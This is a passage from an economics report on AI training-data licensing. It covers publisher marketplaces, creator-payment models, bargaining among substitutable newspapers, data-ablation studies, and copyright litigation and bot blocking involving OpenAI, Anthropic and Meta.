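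Beyond the double bind that Brookings described, the Open Markets Institute objects that the technology companies building marketplaces also buy content, and that they are crowding out start-ups. The worry makes economic sense, because a buyer that runs the marketplace has a reason to keep prices low, may learn what its rivals are buying, and has a say in how the marketplace measures "delivered value". It can give up commission and still come out ahead if it saves more on its own purchases. Tim Frank, the Microsoft executive in charge of making money from AI, told Axios, "We do not have conflicting interests about operating as a platform." That would be easier to believe if most of the marketplace's sales went to other companies, but for now Copilot is the main customer and the marketplace works largely as a way for Microsoft to buy content.

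If each developer buys through only one marketplace, each marketplace becomes a bottleneck, because publishers have to join all of them to reach every buyer. Yahoo does not fit this pattern for now, since it buys from the Internet Licensing Collective and Microsoft has begun to bring it into its own marketplace. Two-sided theory predicts a low fee like Microsoft's from a platform that still needs to attract both publishers and developers, so the fee is weak evidence of what Microsoft would charge once both groups depended on it.

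### When payment replaces customers

Shutterstock and Adobe Stock sell photographers' pictures alongside pictures generated by AI trained on that work. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model this kind of platform in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. In their model, a law that requires the platform to pay creators for training makes the creators richer but takes away most of their customers.

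In the model, two creators of different quality sell through one platform. Suppose 1,000 customers are lined up by taste, with the weaker creator at one end and the stronger at the other. The weaker creator's work is worth up to $40 to a customer and the stronger creator's up to $70, less ten cents for every place between the customer and the creator. An AI trained on both creators' work can match anyone's taste exactly, so its pictures are worth $55 to everyone. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for the AI's. Creators keep 30 percent of their own sales. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $516 and the stronger $902, and a creator who leaves takes their training data with them.

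Luo and colleagues compare two regimes. In one, creators who want to sell on the platform must allow training without payment. In the other, they can refuse, and those who agree share 30 percent of the AI revenue equally. The table applies their formulas to the values in their charts, scaled up to 1,000 customers and expressed in dollars.

| | Before AI | Unpaid training | Paid training |
|---|---|---|---|
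| Price of creators' work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI pictures | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | $516 | $0 | $7,116 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | $2,604 | $2,773 | $8,135 |
| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Customers' gain above the price paid | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

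When training is unpaid, the weaker creator earns money only by selling pictures. If those sales don't cover the $516, the creator leaves, the AI gets worse, and the platform loses far more than it would have made from a few extra AI sales. So the platform holds the price of creators' work at $35.10, at which the weaker creator sells 49 pictures and 30 percent of the proceeds comes to $516.

Once the platform pays creators a share of its AI revenue, it no longer has a reason to protect their sales. The weaker creator's share is $7,631, many times the cost of staying on the platform. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work to $62.50, which sends most of their customers to the AI. It keeps $38.50 from each AI sale, compared with less than $25 from each sale of a creator's work at the old price. Customers switch only because human work costs more, since the AI's quality and price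 and the platform's data are unchanged.

Requiring the platform to pay for training benefits both creators. It also raises the combined gains of all parties, because more customers get pictures that match their taste. Customers lose nearly everything they had gained, since the platform charges exactly what an AI picture is worth to a buyer. The platform loses about $4,000 in this example, so it wouldn't pay without a law. If both creators' costs were about two thirds higher, keeping the weaker one in business through sales would be so expensive that the platform would choose to pay for training. Once AI pictures are worth as much as the stronger creator's best work, a platform that pays for training sells only AI pictures, and both creators earn only data payments.

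The result rests on strong assumptions. There is only one platform, and its AI earns nothing without the creators' data because customers can use a general-purpose AI elsewhere. With only two creators, either can spoil the product by leaving. On a site with a hundred thousand photographers, one departure would hardly matter, and a platform that didn't pay would have little reason to protect any single photographer's sales. The model holds the quality of creators' work fixed, so it can't show whether people would keep making good pictures if nobody bought them directly.

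Luo and colleagues relax some of the other assumptions. If customers struggle with prompts, the weaker creator can get some buyers back, but in the example this happens only when the effort cuts the value of an AI picture from $55 to about $19. If the platform pays each creator according to how much their data improves the AI, rather than equally, a creator whose data adds little may no longer earn enough to stay.

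When creators are unpaid, the outcome is close to what the bottleneck theory predicts. The platform sets the terms, and the weaker creator only covers the cost of taking part. The stronger creator makes a profit only because the platform charges one price for both creators' work, like the mall with a single rent. When payment is required, both creators end up better off than before the AI arrived, contrary to the theory's prediction about money.

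News publishers differ from the creators in the model because an AI developer doesn't sell their articles or set the price. The closest parallel is a search engine that sends readers to publishers and also uses their pages to answer questions. If licence fees could keep publishers in business, the search engine would have less reason to keep sending them readers. The creators' protection in the model also depends on being able to withdraw their data, a condition that fits licences that expire or work that developers need fresh. If the platform had bought permanent rights, it would lose much less when a creator left, and it would have less reason to keep that creator in business through either sales or payments.

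## Substitutable content: why one producer's work adds little on its own

A newspaper that refuses a licence can withhold only the value its own work adds, because the developer still has everyone else's. Newspapers as a group may be worth an enormous amount to the developer, but no single newspaper can threaten to withhold all of that value.

### Ten newspapers, one set of events

Suppose ten newspapers cover the same events. One newspaper's articles would be worth 60 to a developer that had no others. A second newspaper adds some detail and raises the value to 80, a third raises it to 90, and the tenth adds only 0.5, bringing the total to 100. Suppose also that licensing costs the newspapers nothing and that every negotiation splits the gain equally.

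| Newspapers | Value of them all | Loss if one leaves | Fee for each, bargaining alone | Total fees, bargaining alone | Total fees, bargaining as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 94 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 47 |
| 5 | 96 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 48 |
| 6 | 97 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 48.5 |
| 7 | 98 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 49 |
| 8 | 99 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 49.5 |
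| 9 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 49.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 50 |

Ten newspapers that bargain separately get 0.25 each, or 2.5 in total, and the developer keeps 97.5. If they bargained together, they would get 50 for the same articles, because the developer would lose 100 if all ten refused but loses only 0.5 if one does. A newspaper that was the only one to cover the events would get 30, twelve times what the ten get in total when they bargain separately, even though the ten provide better coverage.

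The newspapers do worse if licensing loses them readers. Suppose each would lose 3 by signing. The developer then licenses only four newspapers, because a fifth would add just 2. Any of the other six would sign for slightly more than 3, so the four can't get much more than that either. Their fees barely cover their losses, though their combined coverage is worth 94.

The Shapley value is a fairer-looking way to divide the value. It gives each participant its average contribution over every order in which the participants could join. A newspaper adds 60 if it joins first, 20 if it joins second and 0.5 if it joins last. Its contributions over the ten equally likely positions total 100, so the average is 10, which is forty times what a newspaper gets by bargaining alone.

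The market price of a newspaper's articles need not be close to 10. If all ten newspapers received 10, they would take the whole 100 and leave the developer nothing, so the figure measures contribution and can't serve as a price. If the developer counts as an eleventh participant, without which the articles earn nothing from AI, the same averaging gives it about 83 and each newspaper about 1.7. A newspaper can't insist on even 1.7, because the Shapley value includes the cases where it is the first newspaper to join, and those cases don't arise for a developer that can sign the other nine. Such a developer would lose only 0.5 without the tenth newspaper, so it would not pay 1.7 to include it.

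Some contributions are too small to justify negotiation. In a copyright case brought by authors, Meta (2025) argued that no market existed for licensing their books for training and that none was likely to form. As the defendant, Meta had an interest in this argument, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record a counterexample in HarperCollins, a large book publisher that licenses titles individually and splits the fee with the author. Negotiating for many authors at once helps the publisher do this.

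### Selling data that describes somebody else

Economists had studied the same problem in personal data. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, show that people who sell their data lower the price of other people's. If two friends have nearly identical tastes, a platform that has bought one friend's shopping history can predict what the other will buy. The second friend then has little privacy left to protect and will sell her own history for almost nothing. Her sale also exposes the first friend, who can't ask for much either. The platform can therefore buy both histories very cheaply, even if the second friend cares a great deal about privacy.

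The effect is large even when the overlap is partial. Suppose a platform would have to pay one person $50 for her data if nobody else sold. If the correlation between two such people is 0.9, each accepts about $22 once the other sells, according to the formula Acemoglu and colleagues derive. The platform then pays $44 for both, less than it would pay for one alone.

In *The economics of social data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022) study a single intermediary that buys data from many consumers and resells it. It has to compensate each consumer only for what her own data changes, not for what other people's data reveal about her. When the intermediary sells anonymous data, they find that the payment to each consumer shrinks as the number of consumers grows, and the total may shrink too. The newspapers' total fees fall similarly, from 30 to 2.5.

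Overlap between people's data lowers the minimum price a seller will accept, because other people's data have already revealed her information, whereas overlap between newspapers mainly lowers the maximum a developer will pay. It can also lower a newspaper's minimum, because the tenth newspaper loses readers to AI answers based on the other nine whether or not it signs a deal.

### Why original work can suffer most

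The newspapers in the example have already written their articles. *Market Design for AI* asks what happens to work that creators have yet to make, when the price decides how much effort they put in. A single AI firm buys from many creators, and each creator's work is an imperfect answer to a user's question:

*s*_i = *X* + ε_i + β_i η

*X* is the best possible answer and *s*_i is what creator *i* produces. The creator's own error, ε_i, shrinks with effort. The shared error, η, comes from a trend or bias common to many people's work, and β_i measures how far creator *i* follows it. β_i is close to zero for an original creator and high for an imitator. The firm combines the creators' work into one estimate of *X* and earns more when the estimate is more precise.

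The firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creator decides how much to supply. Suppose each hour of an original creator's effort adds $100 to the firm's revenue. The first hour costs the creator $1, the second $2, and so on, so 100 hours would be worth working. At $50 an hour, the creator works 50 hours, and the firm takes in $5,000 and pays $2,500, for a profit of $2,500. At $60, the creator would work 60 hours, but the firm's profit would fall to $2,400 because it would be paying more for every hour. The firm therefore offers $50, and the creator does half the work that would be worthwhile.

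An imitator's effort falls less far below the efficient amount than an original creator's does. Another hour of work that resembles everyone else's is worth little when such work is plentiful, but its value rises quickly as the supply shrinks, so a firm that cuts its purchases soon finds the next hour worth buying. With a very large number of identical imitators, each works about 79 percent of the efficient amount, against 50 percent for the original creator. *Market Design for AI* calls this difference the "originality penalty".

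Originals don't get a lower rate, although the name could suggest they do. The model's equations imply that the firm pays every creator half of what their last unit of effort adds, which is a larger sum for an original than for an imitator. There is little need for more imitation, so little is lost when imitators hold back. Original creators should be putting in a lot of work, but the firm's price leads them to do much less than they should.

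In the model, the firm's power to set prices causes the overall shortfall in good work, while overlap determines which creators fall furthest short. Overlap doesn't widen the overall shortfall because the firm buys from everybody and already allows for overlap when it decides how much to buy, as a planner acting for everyone would. A January 2026 draft of *Market Design for AI* attributed much of the shortfall to overlap, and the July version corrects this. If buyer power is the cause, creators need a counterweight to the buyer, such as the intermediary that the paper proposes. This doesn't solve the ten newspapers' problem, because overlap cuts their share of the money even when each of them bargains as an equal.

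*Market Design for AI* also models the market over time. Imitators start using the firm's AI to help them write, so the shared error grows as the AI improves. The firm pays everyone the same price because it can't tell original work from the rest. If there are nine imitators for every original creator and extra imitation adds almost nothing, nine tenths of the firm's spending is wasted, so it can't afford to pay more than a tenth of what original work is worth. If the original creators leave, the AI's precision reaches a ceiling that no amount of imitation can raise, which the paper calls the "curse of precision".

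This long-run prediction is less certain because it assumes a firm that considers only immediate profit. The paper concedes that a firm able to pay by type of creator could keep the originals. Some developers can already pay this way. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe Mercor, a company with $450 million in annual recurring revenue, which finds experts to write specialised training data and pays them by the hour. Paying for originality is harder when a developer buys a bulk licence to millions of articles.

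### More than one buyer

*Market Design for AI* assumes a single buyer and mentions rival AI firms only in a footnote. This is the assumption most open to challenge. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas chart 78 training-data deals and describe the market as relatively concentrated, but it has several buyers and most licences are non-exclusive.

A second buyer helps the original creator, but less than one might expect. Suppose another developer also earns $100 from each hour of the creator's work, and both can use the result. Each knows that the other's money also keeps the creator working, so each offers less than it would alone. Each developer's best offer is about $33 an hour. The creator gets $67 an hour, works 67 hours and earns about $4,400 instead of $2,500. But each hour is worth $200 to the two developers together, so 200 hours would be worthwhile, and the creator works only a third of that.

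An exclusive contract would make the two developers bid against each other, in this example up to $100 an hour. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that exclusivity earns a premium. Acemoglu and colleagues, who consider platforms that compete for users as well as data, find that competition doesn't cure low data prices and may make matters worse. So the figures of 50 and 79 percent are for a market with one buyer, but pay for overlapping work can be low even with several buyers.

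The model also assumes that the firm can pay for effort directly. This assumption is reasonable for code that must pass a test or answers that an expert marks against a rubric. It fits investigative reporting less well, and a price paid today can't change the effort that went into an archive.

### Work that is hard to replace

Overlap weakens producers because their work is interchangeable, but some work has no close substitute. For a newspaper, the clearest example is breaking news. Suppose all ten newspapers cover the same 90 percent of stories and each has another 1 percent to itself. Losing one newspaper now costs the developer 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the shared stories and 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 on the exclusives. The exclusive 1 percent therefore gives the newspaper more leverage than the shared 90 percent, and it more than doubles the fee.

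An exclusive doesn't last long, because copyright doesn't protect facts and rivals can retell the story within hours. As soon as one does, the newspaper's leverage over that story falls from 60 to 20. *Market Design for AI* compares imitators to reporters covering the same news, where the first report is highly valuable and later ones add almost nothing. The newspaper would do better to sell a continuing feed that includes future exclusives than to sell stories one at a time.

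A live forum is hard to replace because its users post things there that they post nowhere else. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. No single Reddit user could get anything for a few hundred comments, but the site's terms let the company license everyone's comments and keep the money, so Reddit bargains like the ten newspapers acting as one. This leverage can weaken, since it depends on people continuing to post. *Market Design for AI* cites research showing a large fall in traffic to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT appeared.

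The value of a famous song catalogue depends on the product. A developer teaching a model what pop music sounds like could probably leave out one catalogue and use others. But someone who asks a music service for a Beatles song won't accept a different band, and may give up on a service with gaps. Suppose a service is worth 100 with the catalogues of three record companies but only 40 with any two. Each catalogue then adds 60 to the other two. If the companies bargain separately and each gets half of what it adds, they receive 30 each, or 90 in total. If they bargained as one, they would get half of 100, or 50. The record companies gain by bargaining separately because the service loses most of its value without any one of them, whereas the newspapers lose by it because any of them can replace another.

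### What happens when developers leave sources out

A developer can measure a source's marginal contribution by training one model with it and one without it. Measuring Shapley values exactly would require a model for every combination of sources, which means 1,023 models for ten newspapers and a 349-digit number of models for 1,158 publishers.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained three small models of 1.5 billion parameters each. They trained the first on a large collection of educational web text. For the second, they left out websites that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, which removed 8 percent of the text. For the third, they also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4 percent.

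The model averaged 42.5 percent on ten general tests when trained on all the data, 42.8 percent without the blocked sites, and 42.6 percent without the news publishers as well. Removing the news publishers didn't hurt its performance on questions about changing facts or political claims either. Fan and colleagues think other sites had republished much of the material. Passages matching New York Times articles appeared in 0.35 percent of documents before they removed the blocked sites and in 0.27 percent afterwards.

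This result is worse for publishers than the ten-newspaper example, where the newspapers are worth 100 as a group, because here the whole group left and the scores barely moved. Jointly refusing to license their articles would have been a weak threat against a developer training models like these, because the developer could still have collected copies elsewhere.

Some sources did improve scores. On questions written from New York Times articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9 percent and the one trained without the blocked sites scored 27.5 percent. Fan and colleagues also trained a model without the blocked sites, then added some of them late in training. Adding medical sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63 percent, and on public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. Adding news sites didn't improve its answers to questions drawn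 from Reuters articles. This may be because medical publishers have fewer imitators on the open web than news publishers do.

These differences are small, and the tests are noisy. On one of the ten general tests, the score rose by five points when Fan and colleagues removed text, so the tests couldn't measure what a single newspaper adds. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for larger models, and the larger models they compared had memorised more of the newspaper's text. The experiment also covers only training, and an assistant that looks up this morning's news has far fewer copies to use instead.

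Whole collections of web pages can also often substitute for one another. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) tests this for Arabic, Hindi and Turkish by combining several collections and then removing every document that appears only in the best one. The Hindi and Turkish models trained only on documents found in more than one collection still beat models trained on the best collection, and the Arabic model matched its counterpart. The Arabic and Turkish models got worse when trained on everything except the removed documents, so some of those documents had been useful. The collections are overlapping copies of the same web, so they are easier to substitute for one another than publishers would be.

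Languages with less text online offer fewer substitutes. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter Norwegian models after the government asked for evidence to help it design a compensation scheme for authors. Adding publishers' books and newspapers together tended to improve the models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. The larger collection also contained more foreign-language text, so the improvement may not be due only to the publishers' work. The results cover publishers as a group, so they could help set the size of a common fund but can't show what any one newspaper should receive.

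Rare material isn't always valuable for training. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a collection of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, in which digitised books and government reports make up 0.6 percent of the documents but supply 35 percent of the distinct words, though some of those may be scanning errors. When the researchers left out one type of source at a time and retrained a model, removing ordinary web pages, about half of all the documents, hurt the model most. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.06 to 6.58.

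## Outside options: lawsuits, blocking and doing without

A publisher that refuses a licence usually wants the developer to stop using its articles. In the example of the assistant with 50 million users, refusal stopped the use and the lost visits came back, so the publisher needed at least $1.5 million to sign. Refusal is often less effective.

Suppose the developer can lawfully use the articles without a licence, and keeps using and citing them. The publisher gains $1 million a year from citations and loses $2.5 million in visits whether or not it signs. Any payment leaves it better off, so the least it will accept is zero. The developer has little reason to offer more, because it already has what the licence would give it.

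Now suppose that refusing a deal removes only the publisher's citations. The developer writes its answers from other newspapers' accounts of the same events, and readers still don't visit the publisher's site. The publisher loses $2.5 million without a deal and $1.5 million with one, so it would pay up to $1 million to be included.

| If the publisher refuses | Publisher's result without a deal | Result with a deal, before any payment | Lowest payment it accepts |
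|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops using the articles | $0 | −$1.5m | $1.5m |
| The developer keeps using and citing them | −$1.5m | −$1.5m | $0 |
| Only the citations stop | −$2.5m | −$1.5m | −$1m |

The articles and the readers are the same in every row. The publisher's price depends on how much of the use it can stop by saying no. It can try to stop that use either by suing or by blocking the developer's bots.

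### Two rulings on books

American developers defend unlicensed copying mainly as fair use, an exception in copyright law. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The purpose helps the copier if it is "transformative", meaning different from the purpose of the original. Judges apply the factors to each use separately, so a developer can win on one use of a book and lose on another.

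Anthropic did that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought in 2024. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on their books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* explains that the second finding exposed Anthropic to potentially massive statutory damages. A court can award these without proof of loss, and they run from $750 to $150,000 per work when the copying was wilful. For the 482,460 books that the case eventually covered, they would have totalled between about $362 million and $72 billion.

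Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the books, a response that Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls unusually robust. The first payments, of $2,203.56 per book, were due in the week of 23 November. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says this is about 70 percent of the full payment, which implies about $3,150 per book. The rest is due after Anthropic pays the remaining settlement money.

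Anthropic paid the $3,000 per book for piracy, so it is not the market price of training on a book. Alsup also allowed the company to scan print books it had bought, so under this ruling a developer can train on a book for the price of one copy.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by 13 authors. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that its use of their books had affected the market for those books, according to WBHM's *In a first-of-its-kind decision, an AI company wins a copyright infringement lawsuit*. But Chhabria also wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders", because their models could flood the market with competing books. The Copyright Office lists this market dilution among the harms of training.

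The two judges reached the same result, but their reasoning leaves authors with very different prospects. Under Alsup's, an author has nothing more to sell for training once the developer has bought a copy, whereas under Chhabria's, an author who can prove dilution can demand payment for the training itself. Chhabria's remarks on dilution did not decide the case, so other judges do not have to follow them.

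The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026, calling the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Ross's tool competed directly with Westlaw, so the case is a poor match for a general chatbot trained on novels and a somewhat better one for an assistant that answers questions about the news.

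Opinion on Thomson Reuters v. ROSS is divided. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the Third Circuit's decision a disservice to fair use.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

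The New York Times considered a deal with OpenAI before suing it and Microsoft in December 2023, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*. Four other news organisations have cases alongside it before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, and together the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million articles. On 4 September 2026 the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Stein for summary judgment, which would decide central questions without a trial, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026).

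OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats training and grounding as separate uses, and the facts support this distinction. For training, OpenAI relied heavily on billions of pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had already collected. OpenAI argues that the models learned language and facts from the articles and hardly ever reproduce them. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that repeated an article's text word for word, and the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. More than 95 percent of the Times articles in the case appeared before OpenAI existed, and two thirds appeared before 1981.

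The company argues that grounding ("Browse" in the filing) takes only facts, which nobody owns, and that publishers who left their sites open had agreed to it.

The publishers' motion covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). A complete victory would therefore leave open whether OpenAI can ground its answers in new articles, which is the use publishers can sell repeatedly.

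The federal government took OpenAI's side on training. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September, argues that training can't substitute for an article because it reveals nothing to the public. In the government's view, any harm has to come from what the model later writes, which a court should judge as a separate use. Even then, an output harms the market in the legal sense only if it resembles the protected wording of the original. Competition from new AI-written articles therefore doesn't count, and the government concludes that Chhabria's dilution theory fails. The filing compares training to the teenage Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and points out that Didion owed Hemingway nothing for the books she later wrote.

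The comparison leaves out the scale that worried Chhabria. A model can add as many books to the market as its users ask for, while Didion could add only her own. The government's point about separate uses is stronger, but it helps OpenAI less with grounding, where the developer copies an article to answer a question about the events in it. The filing doesn't discuss grounding, though it does note that publishers can still license real-time and paywalled content whatever the courts decide about training.

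A Times spokesman said the government was siding with "trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators, according to The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). Stein does not have to follow the government's view.

Two weeks later the court unsealed internal messages that help the publishers. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, who wrote that the company's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that a chatbot can give people information without a visit to the source. According to Microsoft's figures, links to the Times and the Daily News drew 83 to 93 percent fewer clicks per appearance in its Copilot assistant than in its Bing search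 engine.

The messages are good evidence that AI products take readers from publishers. The main question in the case is whether copyright law prevents that kind of harm. OpenAI relies on a 2015 decision about Google's scanning of books, in which the appeals court above Stein's held that copyright generally doesn't protect against sales lost because readers learned a fact from a short extract. If Stein reads that decision broadly, OpenAI could win even if Turley is entirely right about substitution. The publishers have a better chance if he reads it narrowly, so that it doesn't cover a machine that copies whole articles in order to replace them.

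The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, its position is that training was probably fair use, but fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If the court drew that distinction, old archives would fall in the second row of the table, where refusal changes nothing, and newly published articles would be closer to the first. Stein had not ruled by the start of November 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

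### Pricing an uncertain ruling

A publisher and an AI developer can settle a lawsuit before a judge rules. Suppose a publisher sues over 100,000 articles, and winning would bring the statutory minimum of $750 per article, or $75 million. Both sides think the publisher has a 30 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $5 million.

The publisher expects to gain 0.3 × $75 million − $5 million = $17.5 million from a trial. The developer expects to lose 0.3 × $75 million + $5 million = $27.5 million. Both prefer any settlement between those figures to a trial, and if they split the difference, the developer pays $22.5 million, or $225 per article. A ruling in another case that raised the publisher's chance of winning to 60 percent would double the payment to $45 million. A ruling that cut it to 5 percent would make the publisher's expected award smaller than its legal bill,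 so its threat to go to trial would no longer be believable.

The same reasoning applies to a licence for future use. If there is a 30 percent chance that a court would stop the use, the publisher in the 50-million-user example would need 0.3 × $1.5 million = $450,000 a year to sign. This amount falls between the first and second rows of the table.

Settlements fail when the two sides disagree about the odds. For example, a publisher that puts its chance of winning at 60 percent wants at least $40 million, and a developer that puts the publisher's chance at 20 percent will pay no more than $20 million, so they go to court. The sums at stake can also make a developer reluctant to concede anything. At $750 per article, damages for the 10.8 million articles in the New York cases would total $8.1 billion. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles, whether the owners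 registered them properly, and whether damages should be counted per article.

A lawsuit is a poor outside option for a small producer. With 1,000 articles, the publisher in the example could expect $225,000 from a case that costs $5 million. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* got around this problem by suing as a class, in which a few named people represent everybody in the same position and the lawyers take their fee from the total. That worked because Anthropic had wronged every author in the same way. Claims of market harm are harder to combine, since a textbook and a thriller may lose different amounts.

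Lawsuits are also slow, and some developers have treated that as a reason to copy first. *Agentic Copyright* quotes an investor in Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, as saying that the investment would probably not have happened if Suno had started out with record-label deals. Suno later settled with Warner Music and took a licence, by which time it had a product and could afford to pay.

### What blocking stops

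A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages to leave alone. Each bot identifies itself by a name, called its user agent, and a well-behaved bot follows the file. Compliance is voluntary, so a bot can ignore the file and copy the pages anyway.

A site can go beyond asking bots to stay away by setting its server to refuse them, which is known as a hard block. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses of its bots, which makes them easy to refuse. In April 2024 the Times set up a hard block against the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users. Network companies can block bots for many sites at once, and Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly added sites in July 2025. Hard blocks work well against bots that identify themselves but much less well against those that pose as ordinary readers.

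A publisher that blocks AI bots late may also lose legal rights. OpenAI argues that search engines have copied the open web for decades, that everybody in the business knows how to opt out, and that a site that doesn't opt out has given permission. It says the Times knew about its bot and waited nearly a year to block it. Courts accepted similar arguments from Google in 2006 and Yahoo in 2008. The main obstacle is a 2013 ruling against Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, in which another judge in Stein's court reasoned that a site can't use robots.txt to specify which uses it allows. OpenAI replies that it runs separate bots for separate uses, so publishers can choose among them. If Stein agrees, a publisher that leaves its site open while it negotiates will be giving away the permission it is trying to sell.

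Even blocking a developer's bots promptly and completely does not stop all copying. OpenAI says that more than 96 percent of the copies the publishers attribute to Browse were short extracts that came with Bing's search results, and that it never requested those pages from the publishers' sites. Blocking OpenAI's bots would not have prevented those copies unless the publishers had also left Bing. Leaving Google would be harder still, because its search engine sends publishers far more readers.

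Blocking crawlers from a publisher's site also doesn't protect copies of its articles on other sites. OpenAI says it removed the publishers' own web addresses from its training data, but such a filter catches only the original pages. When Fan and colleagues removed the sites that block AI crawlers from a training dataset, most passages matching Times articles remained.

Blocking for grounding puts more pressure on a developer because there are fewer copies of a recent article. The publisher also loses its citations, but the Copilot figures suggest these are worth little. A publisher that blocks only Copilot therefore gives up little, and if the block really keeps its reporting out of the answers, the publisher is in the first row of the table.

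The other half of the calculation, the visits that AI answers replace, is in dispute. Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, compared individual users' browsing and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI uses this finding to argue that it has done no harm, but it could also use it in bargaining. If the publisher in the example loses no visits, being cited is pure gain, and the publisher would pay up to $1 million for the citations even if refusal stopped the use entirely.

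Goldfarb's result deserves some weight, because it rests on individual data and, by OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts have criticised it without producing an estimate of their own. But it comes from a defendant's expert and concerns past behaviour, and the Pew figures on Google's summaries suggest the opposite. Turley expected substitution to grow as the products improved. Goldfarb and Turley could both be right, in which case a publisher that signs a five-year licence at a price based on today's losses will have sold too cheaply.

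### What developers can use instead

A developer that can't or won't license has several substitutes, and most of them replace training data.

| Substitute | Training | Fine-tuning | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the developer already has | Most of it | Some | Only questions about the past |
| Bought books | Books | Some | Reference questions, with more legal risk |
| Text from sites that allow copying or use open licences | Most of it, in tests on small models | Some | Official and reference sources |
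| Synthetic data | Some | Much of it where answers can be checked | No |
| Commissioned expert work | Too little of it | Much of it | No |

An AI developer's cheapest alternative to licensing is to use the copies it already has. The age of the Times articles in the New York case shows how much of its archive a newspaper can no longer withdraw, unless a court orders the copies deleted. The Department of Justice has argued in advance against broad remedies, saying that a few outputs that reproduce articles could not justify cutting off training.

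The option of buying a book limits what its author can charge for training. If one copy costs $20 and Alsup is right, a developer that pays $2,000 for a licence is paying mostly for things other than the text, such as clean files, quick delivery and protection if a higher court disagrees with Alsup. Those things have some value, which may be why HarperCollins found a buyer for its authors' books. But the limit depends on Alsup's reading of the law, and Chhabria's would remove it for authors who can prove dilution.

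Fan and colleagues trained small models without data from sites that block AI crawlers, and the models did no worse on general tests. But most of the remaining data was ordinary web text whose owners hadn't objected. Openly licensed text, which anyone may reuse, is much scarcer, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of respecting refusals than of training only on openly licensed text.

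Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. It works best where a computer can check the result. A developer can have a model attempt a million programming exercises, run the code, and keep the solutions that pass. The producer of a programming textbook therefore competes with material that costs almost nothing to make. Synthetic data cannot replace reporting on new events, such as what a minister said yesterday.

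Commissioned work costs more but fits a developer's needs more closely. Experts hired through firms such as Mercor write the examples that fine-tuning needs, so the developer does not have to rely on fair use. This weakens the bargaining position of academic and professional publishers more than that of newspapers, because a cardiologist can write out what a textbook explains. Only scarce, specialised work justifies the wages, so nobody would rebuild a whole training set this way.

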